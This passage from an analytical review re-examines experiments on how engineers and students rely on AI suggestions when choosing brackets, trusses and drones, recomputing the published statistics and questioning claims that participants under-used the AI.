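Participants had a good idea of how often the model was right. Their median estimate was 70% in two of the three groups, against a true figure of 71%. It is unclear how they worked this out, since nobody told them which of their answers were right. They may have counted how often the model agreed with them, but that would have led to answers of about 60%. The median following rates imply agreement in about 63% of the 30 trials in Experiment 1 and 57% in Experiment 2, and the survey offered only multiples of ten. The medians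 of 70% therefore slightly favour the researchers' view that participants could judge the model's accuracy, perhaps from the practice trials.

### Did participants underuse the suggestions?

The argument that participants under-used the AI depends on treating 71% as the expected rate of following its suggestions. The paper describes this as the rate for a participant who agreed with the model completely, but such a participant would follow 100% of the suggestions. Someone who always picked the higher-ranked bracket would follow 71%, accepting all 15 correct suggestions and rejecting all 6 incorrect ones. But someone who accepted all 6 incorrect suggestions and only 9 of the correct ones would also follow 15 of the 21 suggestions, or 71%, and would be right just 43% of the time.

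A better comparison is with a person who ignores the model. The calculations that follow are not in the paper, but they use only its published figures. In Experiment 1, a participant with the median scores followed 11 of the 15 correct suggestions (73%) and 1 of the 6 incorrect ones (17%). That makes 12 out of 21, which is the reported 57%. It also makes 16 right choices out of 21, which is the reported accuracy of 76%. (Medians do not always combine this neatly. The same sum gives 57% for the group in Experiment 2 that saw examples, whose actual median was 62%.)

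Someone who covers up the suggestions and picks the higher-ranked bracket 76% of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's, will have a following rate of

0.76 × 0.71 + 0.24 × 0.29 = 0.61.

People who were equally accurate but never looked at the model would have a following rate of 61%, or about 13 of the 21 suggestions. Participants followed almost the same number, with medians of 12 in Experiment 1 and 13 in Experiment 2.

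The same calculation shows why comparing the following rate with the model's accuracy is a poor test. If h is the person's accuracy and a is the model's, a person who ignores the model will fall short of a by

(1 − h)(2a − 1).

This is above zero whenever the person sometimes makes mistakes and the model is more accurate than a coin toss. The test would therefore classify anyone who ignores such a model as "under-using" it, including a person who is 95% accurate and has good reason to ignore it.

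*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a paper on decision support in industrial tasks, lists a following rate above the system's accuracy as one possible sign of excessive reliance. A rate below the accuracy is not necessarily too low, however. Another possible sign is accepting incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones, but participants in the bracket experiments accepted correct suggestions far more often. A third sign can't be checked here because it requires knowing what people would have chosen without support, and Nandy and colleagues did not ask participants for an answer before showing them the suggestion.

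The participants' mistakes are evidence against a strong aversion to the model. In Experiment 1, the participant with the median scores rejected four correct suggestions and accepted one incorrect suggestion. Because 15 of the 21 suggestions were correct, someone who ignored the model and made five mistakes would, on average, reject 3.6 correct suggestions and accept 1.4 incorrect ones. The median participant's split is the closest whole-number match to that average.

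Ignoring the model may even have been sensible. If participants would have been right 76% of the time without help, they were more accurate than the model and had no general reason to defer to it when they disagreed. Following every suggestion would have lowered their score from 16 to 15 out of 21. Nandy and colleagues similarly suggest that participants may have realized during practice that they could beat the model, and they cite earlier work in which people trusted a model more once it outperformed them. They also note that the model's 71% accuracy may be close to the level at which people start to lose trust, because a 2017 study by Yu and colleagues found that trust declined at 70% accuracy but not at 80%.

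However, participants achieved 76% with the suggestions on the screen, so this figure doesn't show how well they would have done without suggestions. Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure this. If participants would have scored only 60% on their own, the suggestions helped them a great deal, and participants should usually have switched when they disagreed with the model. The published results can't rule this out.

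The six trials with incorrect suggestions don't establish how accurate participants would have been without suggestions. Typical accuracy was 83% on those six pairs and 73% on the 15 pairs with correct suggestions. If suggestions only ever draw people toward the suggested option, participants without them would have scored at least 83% on the six pairs and at most 73% on the 15. The six pairs would then have been easier from the start, and the 10-point difference would reflect the brackets instead of the advice. Otherwise, some participants must have reacted against the suggestions, or the difference must be due to chance.

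The sets of pairs quite likely differed in difficulty. Every participant saw incorrect suggestions on the same six pairs, and the researchers list this incomplete counterbalancing as a limitation. They matched the sets on the shape of the brackets, the distance between fronts and the difference in deformation, but variation in their statistical models was greater between pairs than between people, so a few easy pairs among the six could have produced the gap. A control group that saw the same pairs without suggestions would have shown how hard each pair was and whether the suggestions changed anyone's choice.

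### Participants who put strength first

So far, "accuracy" has meant agreement with the researchers' ranking. But even when two brackets are four fronts apart, the higher-ranked one does not necessarily dominate the other, so an engineer can prefer the lower-ranked bracket without making a mistake.

Nandy and colleagues looked at which correct suggestions participants tended to reject. In Experiment 1, participants followed correct suggestions less often when the suggested bracket deformed more and its lower mass did not seem to make up for that. In Experiment 2, they often ignored a correct suggestion when the suggested bracket was lighter and quicker to print but deformed more. Each bracket in such a pair is better on at least one objective, so whether the suggestion was right depends on how much stiffness matters.

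Participants had a reason to care about stiffness, because they read in the background text that the brackets "must support the weight of the engine during handling without breaking or warping". Prioritizing deformation is arguably a correct reading of that requirement.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could affect the results. Suppose an engineer puts stiffness first, applies that priority perfectly and never looks at the suggestions. If the priority reverses the ranking in 4 of the 15 pairs with correct suggestions and in none of the other six, the engineer will follow 11 of the 21 suggestions, or 52%. The researchers will record four cases of neglected good advice, even though every choice was right for the engineer's own purposes. A separate analysis of the pairs in which one bracket dominated the other would show how much of the apparent under-use came from engineers' own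 priorities.

The survey answers suggest that several participants disagreed with the ranking in this way. Some justified their priorities by citing the needs of the aerospace industry, and some ignored an objective they thought unimportant. Others used information the ranking left out, such as how stress was distributed through the part, or judged printing time from a bracket's shape instead of reading it off the graph. Participants' own ratings of their knowledge of structural mechanics and optimization did not predict their accuracy, although self-ratings are a crude measure.

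One of the most accurate participants in Experiment 1 described a rule of thumb that one part was better than another if it had less than half the weight and less than twice the deflection. This amounts to multiplying mass by deformation and preferring the lower result. In the five-design example, the products are 8, 16 and 8 for P1, P2 and P3, 25 for Q1 and 36 for Q2, so the rule puts every design on an earlier front ahead of every design on a later one. It always prefers a dominating design and, unlike a weighted sum, gives the same answer in millimetres as in tenths of a millimetre. It also treats the two objectives evenly, as the ranking does, which probably helped this participant score well.

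The same participant wanted clearer instructions, such as to choose the lightest part whose deflection stayed below a set limit. Nandy and colleagues also suggest that, in practice, engineers might weigh the objectives equally only after checking that the part is strong enough to be safe. If so, the simulated model lacked a requirement that some of the participants whose answers counted as wrong had applied themselves.

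The researchers acknowledge that low accuracy may reflect a mismatch between what the participant and the model considered important, not a lack of skill. But their main claim, that people underused the suggestions "to their detriment", holds only if the ranking is the right standard. Rejecting some of the "correct" suggestions did no harm to a participant who cared most about strength.

### Equivalent suggestions with two and three objectives

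Because the researchers treated either choice as acceptable, equivalent suggestions show whether an arbitrary suggestion can sway people, without any dispute about who was right. With two objectives, the median participant chose the suggested bracket in seven of the nine trials (78%). If people who ignored the suggestions would have chosen it half the time, the suggestions changed more than half of the choices that would otherwise have gone the other way (28 of every 50).

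With three objectives, the effect disappeared. The median following rates were 45% and 44%, neither of which differed significantly from 50%.

Nandy and colleagues suggest that two objectives gave participants too little to go on, so they used the suggestion as a deciding factor. A third objective could have served that purpose instead. One participant in Experiment 2, who had 90% accuracy, described using the remaining measure to decide when two were similar, and checking the model's choice only when all three differed greatly. Many others listed the order in which they had considered the objectives.

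The results for individual pairs partly fit this explanation. In Experiment 1, participants split roughly evenly when two brackets were nearly the same on both objectives. They followed the suggestion much more often when one bracket was much lighter and the other much stiffer. People seem to have relied on the model for difficult trade-offs, but not for near-ties where the choice hardly mattered.

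But the same pattern could arise without any influence from the model. The paper plots one suggested bracket for each pair, so every participant apparently saw the same arbitrary suggestion. If most participants ignored the model but shared preferences that happened to match its suggestions, the following rate would still be high. It would also be highest in the pairs with large differences, where preferences are strongest. Each favourite has an even chance of matching an arbitrary suggestion, so the probability of at least seven matches in nine pairs is about 9%. That is low, but far above the reported p < 0.001, which reflects the number of participants rather than the number of pairs.

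A shared preference for stiff brackets can't explain the result, because most participants followed the suggestion even when the suggested bracket deformed more. A shared preference for the lower product of mass and deformation still could, because that rule sometimes favours the lighter bracket and sometimes the stiffer one. Drawing a new random suggestion for each participant would have separated the effect of the suggestions from that of shared preferences. The most likely explanation is still that the suggestions swayed people in Experiment 1, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

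Experiment 1 also provides some support for the researchers' broader view that participants would have gained from trusting the model more. Those who followed more of the equivalent suggestions tended to be more accurate in the other trials (r = 0.36, p = 0.04). However, the correlation explains only about 13% of the variation in accuracy, and it was weaker and not significant in either group of Experiment 2 (r = 0.16 and 0.12). It could also have arisen without any trust in the model. If the arbitrary suggestions happened to favour brackets with a low product of mass and deformation, people who used the product rule would have followed more of them and also scored well in the other trials.

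The experiments also do not show that the number of objectives caused the difference between 78% and about 45%. Nandy and colleagues did not randomly assign people to two or three objectives. They ran the experiments more than two years apart, with different people, different pairs and a slightly different screen. Participants in Experiment 1 rated their knowledge of multi-objective optimization slightly lower (a median of 3 out of 7, against 4), which the researchers say may have contributed. People's experience of AI may also have changed, since OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two experiments.

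The different pairs also affect the comparison of accuracy, which was about 76% in both experiments. The minimum gap of four fronts was 40% of the largest possible gap in Experiment 2, which had 11 fronts, but only 20% in Experiment 1, which had 21. Nandy and colleagues point out that the pairs in Experiment 2 may therefore have been easier, which could have hidden the extra difficulty of weighing three objectives.

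The screens may also have influenced people's priorities. The researchers warn that the way information is displayed can make one objective seem more important or easier to use, especially to non-specialists. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025) notes that earlier studies found such effects on perceptions and preferences, but mostly for graphics and matters of taste, not physical engineering designs. Experiment 2 added both a third objective and a third axis to the graph, so their effects are hard to separate.

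### Ranking the brackets with some tolerance

Strict non-dominated sorting can put designs on different fronts because of tiny differences. For example, a bracket at (4.1, 4.1) would be on a later front than P2 at (4, 4), even though few engineers would care about a difference of 0.1. Nandy and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with "fuzzy" fronts, which also included any design within a set tolerance of the front on every objective. They used tolerances of 1% and 5% of each objective's range. With a 5% tolerance in the five-design example, the bracket at (4.1, 4.1) would join P2 on the first front.

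The new rankings changed which suggestions counted as correct. The first row for each experiment gives the original counts, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Ranking | Correct | Incorrect | Equivalent | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, strict | 15 | 6 | 9 | 71% |
| Experiment 1, 1% tolerance | 16 | 6 | 8 | 73% |
| Experiment 1, 5% tolerance | 16 | 4 | 10 | 80% |
| Experiment 2, strict | 15 | 6 | 9 | 71% |
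| Experiment 2, 1% tolerance | 17 | 9 | 4 | 65% |
| Experiment 2, 5% tolerance | 15 | 4 | 11 | 79% |

With either tolerance, participants still followed both correct and incorrect suggestions at rates below the model's new accuracy, and Nandy and colleagues conclude that the under-use remains. This check can't support their interpretation because it repeats the same flawed comparison. The rates for a person who ignored the model would still be below its accuracy in every row of the table.

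In Experiment 1, participants still chose equivalent suggestions more than half the time, although the effect was smaller with the 5% tolerance. In Experiment 2, they followed equivalent suggestions more than half the time with one tolerance and less than half the time with the other, so the researchers call the result inconclusive. Under the new rankings, suggestions were also no longer evenly split between left and right, which matters because participants in Experiment 2 followed suggestions on the left more often.

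The changes in the labels may be more informative than the changes in how often participants followed the AI. With a tolerance of 1%, the number of equivalent pairs in Experiment 2 fell from nine to four, so at least five pairs that had been ties now had a winner. A tolerance can break ties as well as create them, because when a design moves up to an earlier front, it no longer holds back the designs behind it, and their ranks can change too. The brackets and the participants' choices stayed the same, so whether a choice counted as a mistake depended on a small technical decision that no participant knew about.

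### The example-based explanations

In Experiment 2, about half the participants also saw an example intended to explain each suggestion. The screen showed a third bracket, described as a similar design that the model had considered when making the suggestion. Participants could click on it to see its mass, deformation and manufacturing time. The researchers chose this method because complex engineering models are hard to explain in words, and because earlier work had found explanations by example relatively easy to understand.

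Seeing examples had no detectable effect on whether participants followed a suggestion or picked the better bracket. The median following rate was 62% with or without examples, and median accuracy was 75% with them and 76% without. In statistical models fitted to individual trials, seeing examples did not significantly predict either outcome. Participants who saw examples rated the AI slightly less accurate (60% against 70%), and the researchers saw a very slight improvement in spotting bad suggestions. They caution that such an improvement would not raise overall accuracy if people also lost trust in good suggestions.

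A group of fewer than 30 people is too small to rule out a modest benefit. A simple comparison of two groups of about 28 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was around three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a change to a screen. The paper's analysis used many trials per person and may have been more sensitive, but it could easily have missed a small effect.

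The examples were also poor explanations of the ranking. The researchers chose each one at random from the same front as the suggested bracket, so it could look quite different and have very different values. In the five-design example, this would be like explaining a suggestion of P1, the lightest bracket, by showing P3, the heaviest. Both are on the first front, but someone who doesn't know how the sorting works would see little connection. One participant complained of "little correlation between the examples and the part, especially in their graphs". In the survey, 15 people said the examples had helped and 14 said they had not.

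A clearer explanation might not have produced more agreement either. One participant correctly guessed that the model weighted every factor equally, but had a lower accuracy score. The researchers think this person probably kept prioritizing one objective. Understanding how the model weighs the objectives doesn't give an engineer a reason to adopt the same weighting, and may give them a good reason to reject the suggestion. Nandy and colleagues conclude that better explanations alone can't resolve such conflicts, and suggest that systems could instead adapt to users who have knowledge that the software lacks.

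## Experiments on truss and drone design

The bracket experiments left unclear how well participants would have chosen without suggestions, and how many of their "mistakes" came from different priorities. An experiment with trusses, which are frameworks of bars joined at their ends, reduces both uncertainties. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, analyzed the choices of 100 mechanical engineering students who worked with an AI that was mostly right for some of them and mostly wrong for others. The students gave their own answer before seeing each suggestion, and all had the same stated goal.

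### A truss task with one agreed score

Each of the 30 problems showed a truss with three supports and two loaded joints. The student picked the change they thought would improve the truss most, saw the AI's suggestion, and then either accepted it or made any other change. The screen showed whether the final change had helped, and the student gained or lost 5 points. After every problem, the student rated how good they and the AI were at designing trusses, on a five-point scale from very bad to very good.

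The researchers built the AI and controlled its accuracy. For half of the students, it was right 80% of the time on the first 20 problems and 20% of the time on the last 10. The researchers swapped the two rates for the other half and warned neither group about the change.

The goal was the highest possible strength-to-weight ratio. This ratio combines two competing objectives into a single score with a fixed trade-off, so adding 10% to the weight is worthwhile only if it adds more than 10% to the strength. Suppose one truss holds 10 kN and weighs 5 kg, while another holds 6 kN and weighs 2.5 kg. The second truss scores higher, 2.4 to 2.0, even if the real load will be 8 kN and it would collapse. A student who rejected a suggestion out of a preference for strength was wrong by the rules of the task, which the student knew. Like the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, this one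 therefore can't show what people do when they disagree with the AI about the goal.

The students found the task hard, getting about a third of the first 20 problems right without the AI. Each right answer earned 5 points and each wrong one lost 5, so the average scores of −36 in the group with the 80% AI and −34 in the other correspond to about 6.4 and 6.6 right answers. The following table shows the scores a student of average ability would have earned by using the AI in different ways. These are calculations from the published averages, not results from the paper, and they assume that the AI's errors were independent of the student's.

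| Over 20 problems | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | −36 | −34 |
| Always accepts the suggestion | +60 | −60 |
| Picks the right answer whenever the student or the AI has it | +73 | −7 |

With the better AI, accepting everything scores nearly as high as accepting only the right suggestions, so an average student had little reason to reject anything. With the worse AI, accepting everything scores 26 points lower than ignoring the AI, while accepting only the right suggestions scores 27 points higher. A suggestion that is usually wrong was also less useful here than it would have been in the bracket experiments. When there are only two options, an AI that is right 20% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, because the engineer can do the opposite of what it suggests. A truss allows many possible changes,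 and an engineer who knows that one is bad still doesn't know which are good.

Chong and colleagues report how acceptance correlated with other measures but not how often students accepted the AI's suggestions, so it is unclear whether students accepted them as often as they should have. They also measure reliance simply as the rate at which students followed the suggestions. The experiment recorded students' first answers, so the same data could show how often students switched and how often switching helped them.

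### Confidence as a reason to accept

Chong and colleagues compared students' self-confidence with how often they followed the AI's suggestions and with their final score over the first 20 problems, before the AI's accuracy changed. With the AI that was 80% accurate, self-confidence was not significantly related to either measure. With the 20% accurate AI, less confident students accepted more suggestions, and from about the sixth problem onwards, more confident students scored higher.

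Participants' skill, measured by their unassisted score, had almost no correlation with how often they followed the AI's suggestions (−0.03 with the better AI and −0.04 with the worse one). Skill correlated with the final score in the group with the worse AI (0.33), but not significantly in the group with the better one (0.11).

The researchers suggest that users' confidence doesn't matter when the AI is good, but that people turn to a poor AI only when they feel unsure. The payoffs in the table suggest that the scores may have a more mechanical explanation. Students who accept most suggestions from the 80% AI score about as well as the AI, whatever their own ability, while those who reject most suggestions from the 20% AI score about as well as they would alone, so better students get higher scores.

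However, the evidence that the two groups differed is weak. A correlation can be significant in one group and not in the other without the two correlations differing significantly. A rough test of the difference between 0.33 and 0.11, with 50 students in each group, gives a p-value of about 0.26.

Another result suggests that these correlations are noisy. In the group with the better AI, students who rated themselves more highly before the first problem tended to be more skilled, but in the group with the worse AI, that correlation was slightly negative. The AI's accuracy on the 20 problems can't have influenced ratings that students gave beforehand. Unless the suggestions changed how well students answered later on their own, the contrast is due to chance in who ended up in which group.

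The lack of correlation between skill and following rate may also be partly an artifact. Skilled students will often choose the same change as the 80% AI before seeing its suggestion, which raises their following rate. If they also switch less often when they disagree with the AI, the two effects can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. Measuring initial agreement and switching separately would test this.

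The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Low self-confidence may lead students to accept a poor AI's suggestions, but accepting them also produces failures, which could lower self-confidence. The best evidence against the second explanation is that students who rated themselves less confident before the first problem later accepted more of the 20% AI's suggestions. Both explanations remain possible for the confidence ratings from problems 16 to 20.

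Chong and colleagues also conclude that students were overconfident. They converted confidence and skill to a scale from 0 to 1 and reported average self-confidence between 0.39 and 0.49, and average skill of 0.18 and 0.17. The skill figures appear to be miscalculated, because the original scores of −36 and −34, on a range from −100 to 100, convert to 0.32 and 0.33. This correction makes the gap considerably smaller. The two scales also aren't really comparable, because 0.5 on the confidence scale meant "neutral", not being right half the time. Students who on average rated themselves slightly below neutral, and were right a third of the time, don't seem greatly overconfident.

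#### From one decision to the next

The correlations above concern differences between students. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* summarizes an earlier analysis of individual decisions in the same experiment. Confidence in the AI and self-confidence both affected the chance of accepting a suggestion, in opposite directions. Presumably confidence in the AI raised acceptance and self-confidence lowered it, which would match the correlations in the group with the 20% AI. This does not contradict the lack of a correlation in the 80% group, because a confident student might follow the AI as often overall as an unconfident one, but less on the problems where they feel sure.

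Students' confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. They may have expected a competent AI from the start, so they learned nothing new from good suggestions. The result also resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in a model after seeing it err.

Students' self-confidence did not respond to the AI's accuracy at first, but it fell after the accuracy changed, whether the AI got better or worse. Any sudden change may unsettle people, or the students may have been losing confidence as the session went on. Their average self-confidence had already fallen over the first 20 problems, from 0.49 to 0.43 with the better AI and from 0.47 to 0.39 with the worse one. The accuracy then changed at the same point for both groups, and there was no third group whose AI stayed the same, so the effect of the change is hard to distinguish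 from fatigue or a run of discouraging results.

The researchers found that students tended to draw the wrong conclusions from feedback, and the set-up made that easy because the feedback concerned only the final change. A student who rejected a suggestion and then lost 5 points learned that their own idea was bad, but not whether the AI's had been good. Someone who distrusted the AI from the start could go through all 20 problems without discovering that it was right 80% of the time. Engineers who reject a design are in a similar position, because usually nobody builds and tests it.

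#### The chess comparison

An overlapping team ran a parallel experiment with chess puzzles. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contains the data from 100 participants and 30 puzzles. As in the truss task, participants chose a move on their own before receiving the AI's help, and its quality changed without notice.

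Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted a suggestion. They also describe a vicious cycle in which people follow a bad suggestion, blame themselves for the result, lose self-confidence, and then rely on the same bad AI even more.

The truss experiment supports only part of this. Students with little self-confidence did accept more suggestions from the poor AI, but their confidence fell only slightly faster with the poor AI than with the good one. Over the first 20 problems it fell by 0.08 with the poor AI and 0.06 with the good one, on a scale with steps of 0.25, so the link from a poor AI to self-doubt was weak. Truss students also took their confidence in the AI into account, which chess players apparently did not. Perhaps people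 hold firmer beliefs about chess computers than about computers that design trusses, so a few bad moves do little to change those beliefs, but neither experiment tests this.

In both tasks, people's confidence in their own ability affects whether they accept advice. This is sensible if their confidence reflects their actual ability, which they need to estimate to follow the switching rule. In the truss study, self-confidence was informative about ability in one group and close to useless in the other.

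### Teams with and without an AI

Students solving separate truss problems start each one with a new truss, whereas in a longer project an accepted suggestion affects all the work that follows. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, studied such projects by giving some teams a deep-learning AI and abruptly changing the design problem partway through. The AI improved the work of low-performing teams before the change, but it made high-performing teams do worse both before and after.

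This pattern can arise even if strong and weak teams are equally willing to follow the AI. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, a strong team 85% and a weak team 55%. If both teams adopt the AI's answer in a random half of their disagreements with it, the strong team falls to 77.5% and the weak team rises to 62.5%. To avoid the loss, the strong team would have to recognize that it was better than the AI overall, or identify the particular decisions where the AI was better.

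Zhang and colleagues found signs that strong teams did not recognize this. Members of these teams reported lower mental demand with the AI and had what the researchers call an "illusion of success". A team that finds the work easier and believes it is doing well has no obvious reason to start rejecting suggestions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, a later summary of the research, instead attributes the strong teams' problems to cognitive overload. That is hard to reconcile with lower mental demand, and the paper's own finding deserves more weight.

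According to the same summary, teams designing truss bridges with the AI started ahead of those without it but later drew level or fell behind. The weaker teams' gains did not last once the problem changed. A short trial of the software on a stable problem would therefore have made the AI look better than it proved to be. Engineering requirements often change during a project, and an assistant that suited the old requirements may keep offering advice that no longer fits.

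### Letting an optimizer lead the search

Software can also take over the search for designs and leave people only the final selection. In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) compared this arrangement with trial and error. The 40 participants, all novice designers and mostly master's students, adjusted a method of reaching for distant objects in virtual reality. Four settings controlled how the virtual hand stretched beyond the real one and how the controller vibrated at the target. The two objectives were the time taken to touch a target and the distance by which the hand overshot it.

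Half of the participants moved sliders and tested whatever designs they liked for up to an hour. The others worked with a real Bayesian optimizer, which builds an approximate model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next design to try. It proposed 40 designs, the first ten at random. These participants tested all 40 and then chose three from the resulting Pareto front.

The optimizer's group produced more accurate designs, with an average overshoot of 1.5 cm against 2.2 cm. Its average time was slightly worse, at 1,185 milliseconds against 1,120, so neither group had the better average on both measures. Chan and colleagues call the optimizer group's result a better solution because the difference in time was not significant. However, a simple test on the published figures gives p of about 0.03 for overshoot and 0.07 for time, so the evidence for the two differences is less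 unequal than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

Which result is better therefore depends partly on how speed and accuracy are weighted. The researchers had put both objectives on a common scale for the optimizer, treating 700 milliseconds as equal to 1 cm. On that scale, the optimizer's group gained 0.7 of a unit in accuracy and lost about 0.09 in speed, so a designer would have to give speed a weight of about 0.88 to prefer the other group's average. Most designers would probably prefer the optimizer's result, but the researchers based the scale on a pilot test with eight people, and a designer of a fast game might choose a different one.

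Other differences between the groups could also have contributed. The optimizer's group spent 78 minutes on the task, compared with 52 for the others, and made 1,440 formal attempts to touch targets (40 designs with 36 targets each). Participants tested the designs themselves, so practice could explain some of the improvement in accuracy. The self-directed group also got practice, since it tried far more designs, although often only briefly.

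Participants who worked with the optimizer reported less mental effort but also a much weaker sense of agency and of ownership of the result. They were about as satisfied with their designs, and as confident in them, as the other group. Their loss of agency is understandable, because they could not refuse to test a proposal and had to pick three designs from a Pareto front that contained only 3.3 on average, so the optimizer had in effect already made most of the selection. An engineer using such a tool at work could reject its proposals, but this experiment does not show how often that would happen or whether it would improve the design.

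### Choosing among AI-generated drones

Generative design software often supplies a large set of candidates without recommending any of them. How people choose from such a set could depend on whether they see pictures, numbers or both. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, dated December 2025, describes a test of this with 156 students at a US university, 29 of them drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 from an engineering design course. A generative AI system had designed the drones using commercially available parts, and the researchers had simulated how each would fly.

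The students had to choose the best drone for each of three jobs from sets of 2, 8 and 16. They saw each set as interactive 3D renderings, as numbers in a table and a chart, and as both together. The researchers compared the choices with a single "optimal" drone in each set, which they identified using Pareto-TOPSIS, a method that favours designs close to the best value on every objective and far from the worst. They gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost.

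The first three rows of the table show how often students picked the optimal drone. The last two, which come from applying the definition of dominance to the published data, show how often they picked any drone on the Pareto front for the same four objectives. (In the set of two, the optimal drone was the only one on the front.)

| | Renderings | Numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal drone, 2 options | 11% | 97% | 64% |
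| Optimal drone, 8 options | 1% | 48% | 30% |
| Optimal drone, 16 options | 1% | 41% | 24% |
| Any drone on the Pareto front, 8 options | 55% | 99% | 96% |
| Any drone on the Pareto front, 16 options | 30% | 83% | 75% |

Students did best with numbers alone and worse when a picture was added. The researchers suggest that pictures may bias people towards familiar shapes, or may reveal something the simulation left out, such as how easy a drone would be to service or how it would behave in a cross-wind.

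The scoring can't distinguish between these explanations, because it used only the simulated numbers. Students who drew on other knowledge could match the optimal drone only by luck. But the instructions defined the best drone as "the design you deem most optimal considering all factors" and told students to think about factors that the AI had not simulated. A student who followed these instructions carefully could therefore score worse than one who ignored them.

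#### Wrong choices and different choices

The comparison of two drones gives the clearest evidence, because one drone dominated the other. It hovered for 429 seconds instead of 212, lifted almost twice as much and cost $187 less. When respondents saw only the numbers, 155 responses were for the better drone. When they also saw the picture, 55 of those changed to the other drone, a conventional design with six propellers in one plane. The better drone looked odd because its propellers were at a different height from its body.

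These people had seen the numbers, since they had just used them to make the opposite choice. Some evidently doubted the simulation's results for such a strange shape. One student wrote of an odd-looking drone in another set, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Another student took the opposite view of the odd drone in the pair, pointing out that "it outperforms B in every metric" and might owe this to its unorthodox design. Only a flight test could show who was right, and the researchers warn that their simulator may have missed relevant factors.

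Six of the eight drones were on the Pareto front. The "optimal" drone hovered for 307 seconds, lifted 45 kg and cost $995, while its most popular competitor hovered for 309 seconds, lifted 11 kg and cost $623. A customer with a small payload and a small budget might well prefer the second. Adding pictures to the numbers lowered accuracy from 48% to 30% when only the "optimal" drone counted as correct. When any drone on the Pareto front was accepted, the pictures raised the share of clearly bad choices from 1% to 4%. This second test is lenient, since a random choice would pass it 75% of the time, but it rejects only choices that nobody who cared about those four objectives could defend.

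Some choices scored as mistakes are defensible even by the researchers' own criteria. In the set of 16, the optimal drone lifted 241 kg, hovered for 238 seconds and cost $1,584. When students saw both pictures and numbers, more of them chose a conventional drone that lifted 154 kg, hovered for 194 seconds and cost about half as much. The scoring counted lift twice, because effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own mass. A standard TOPSIS calculation for the seven drones on the Pareto front gives the optimal drone a score of 0.69 and the conventional one 0.63, where higher is better. If lift counts only once, which is a reasonable change to the weights, the scores become 0.63 and 0.64, and the most popular "mistake" becomes the right answer. The reversal is narrow, and it disappears if the calculation includes the nine dominated drones.

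Effective lift also caused a different problem. The screen did not show it, so students had to subtract the drone's mass from its total lift themselves. One job required a drone that could carry at least 10 kg of monitoring equipment. The $623 drone lifts 10.8 kg but weighs 3.75 kg, which leaves only about 7 kg for the equipment. A student who missed this would have made an error unrelated to their priorities. Scoring only against one optimal drone does not distinguish that error from a preference for a cheaper design.

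The researchers also changed the definition of the optimal drone after collecting the data. Their first method had produced a puzzling difference between the sets of 8 and 16, which led them to run the second group of students with the sets in a different order. They then adopted Pareto-TOPSIS, which they considered more objective, and the puzzle went away. They may have had good reasons for the change, but it means they had not settled which choices were right when the students made them.

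#### The effect of the picture

The effect of the pictures is hard to measure, partly because all three optimal drones happened to look unusual, so a preference for conventional shapes was bound to lower accuracy. With pictures alone, students did far worse than chance (in the set of two drones, their accuracy was 11%, compared with 50% for random guessing). If the best drones had looked conventional, the same preference would have raised accuracy, and the pictures might have appeared to help. Three sets of drones are too few to show how pictures affect judgment in general.

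The order of presentation may also have affected the results. The researchers varied the order of the sets for some students, but everyone seems to have seen the renderings first, then the numbers, and then both. Some of the improvement from renderings to numbers could come from having seen the problem before, although the improvement is too large for that to be the main reason. Scores may have dropped from numbers to both partly because people assumed that a repeated question calls for a new answer. Showing each display to a separate group, or varying the order of the displays, would have ruled out these explanations.

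Accuracy fell as the number of options rose, and the researchers conclude that large sets overwhelm people. But the sets also differed in the job and in how closely the options competed, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary the number of options independently. When students saw only numbers, they avoided dominated drones as often in the set of eight as in the set of two. That rate fell only in the set of 16, from 99% to 83%.

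The researchers recommend letting engineers start with the numbers and see renderings later. This is useful even if the optimal labels are doubtful, because an engineer who changes their mind on seeing a rendering knows that something in it caused the change. They can then check whether it is a real concern, such as stability in wind, or only a dislike of odd shapes.

### A language-model assistant that asks questions

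*Con-Struct* (Vyas, Cheruku and Krishnamurthy, 2025) tested an AI assistant that could discuss trade-offs, unlike the systems described so far. Participants drew two-dimensional structures, such as a bracket or a beam fixed at one end, and tried to reduce both deformation and the amount of material. Some of the 24 participants worked alone, and the rest had a chat assistant based on a commercial vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The assistant received their drawing, the calculated stresses and the history of their changes.

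The researchers did not want to make people dependent on AI solutions, so the assistant mainly asked questions. For example, it asked one user why a new joint in the middle had affected deformation. After the user answered, it confirmed the reasoning, pointed out that the extra bars had used more material, and suggested removing some where the stress was low.

Participants who had the assistant did not produce detectably better designs than those without it. They made fewer changes per minute, drew simpler structures and reported less unnecessary mental effort, which the researchers interpret as more deliberate work. With two groups of about 12, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in quality only if it were very large, around 1.2 standard deviations. The results therefore can't rule out a useful benefit or a harmful effect.

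The study did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it doesn't measure how people respond to a language model's errors. Its design does raise a problem that the bracket and truss experiments avoided. The assistant had access to a picture of an optimized structure that the participants could not see. Any such structure strikes some balance between deformation and material use, and the assistant could lead participants towards that balance through the questions it asked. Users can compare a direct suggestion with their own priorities and reject it, but it is harder to reject a question about whether some of the bars are necessary, even when the question is based on the assumption that saving material matters more than stiffness.

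## Experiments on explanations, confidence scores and required justification

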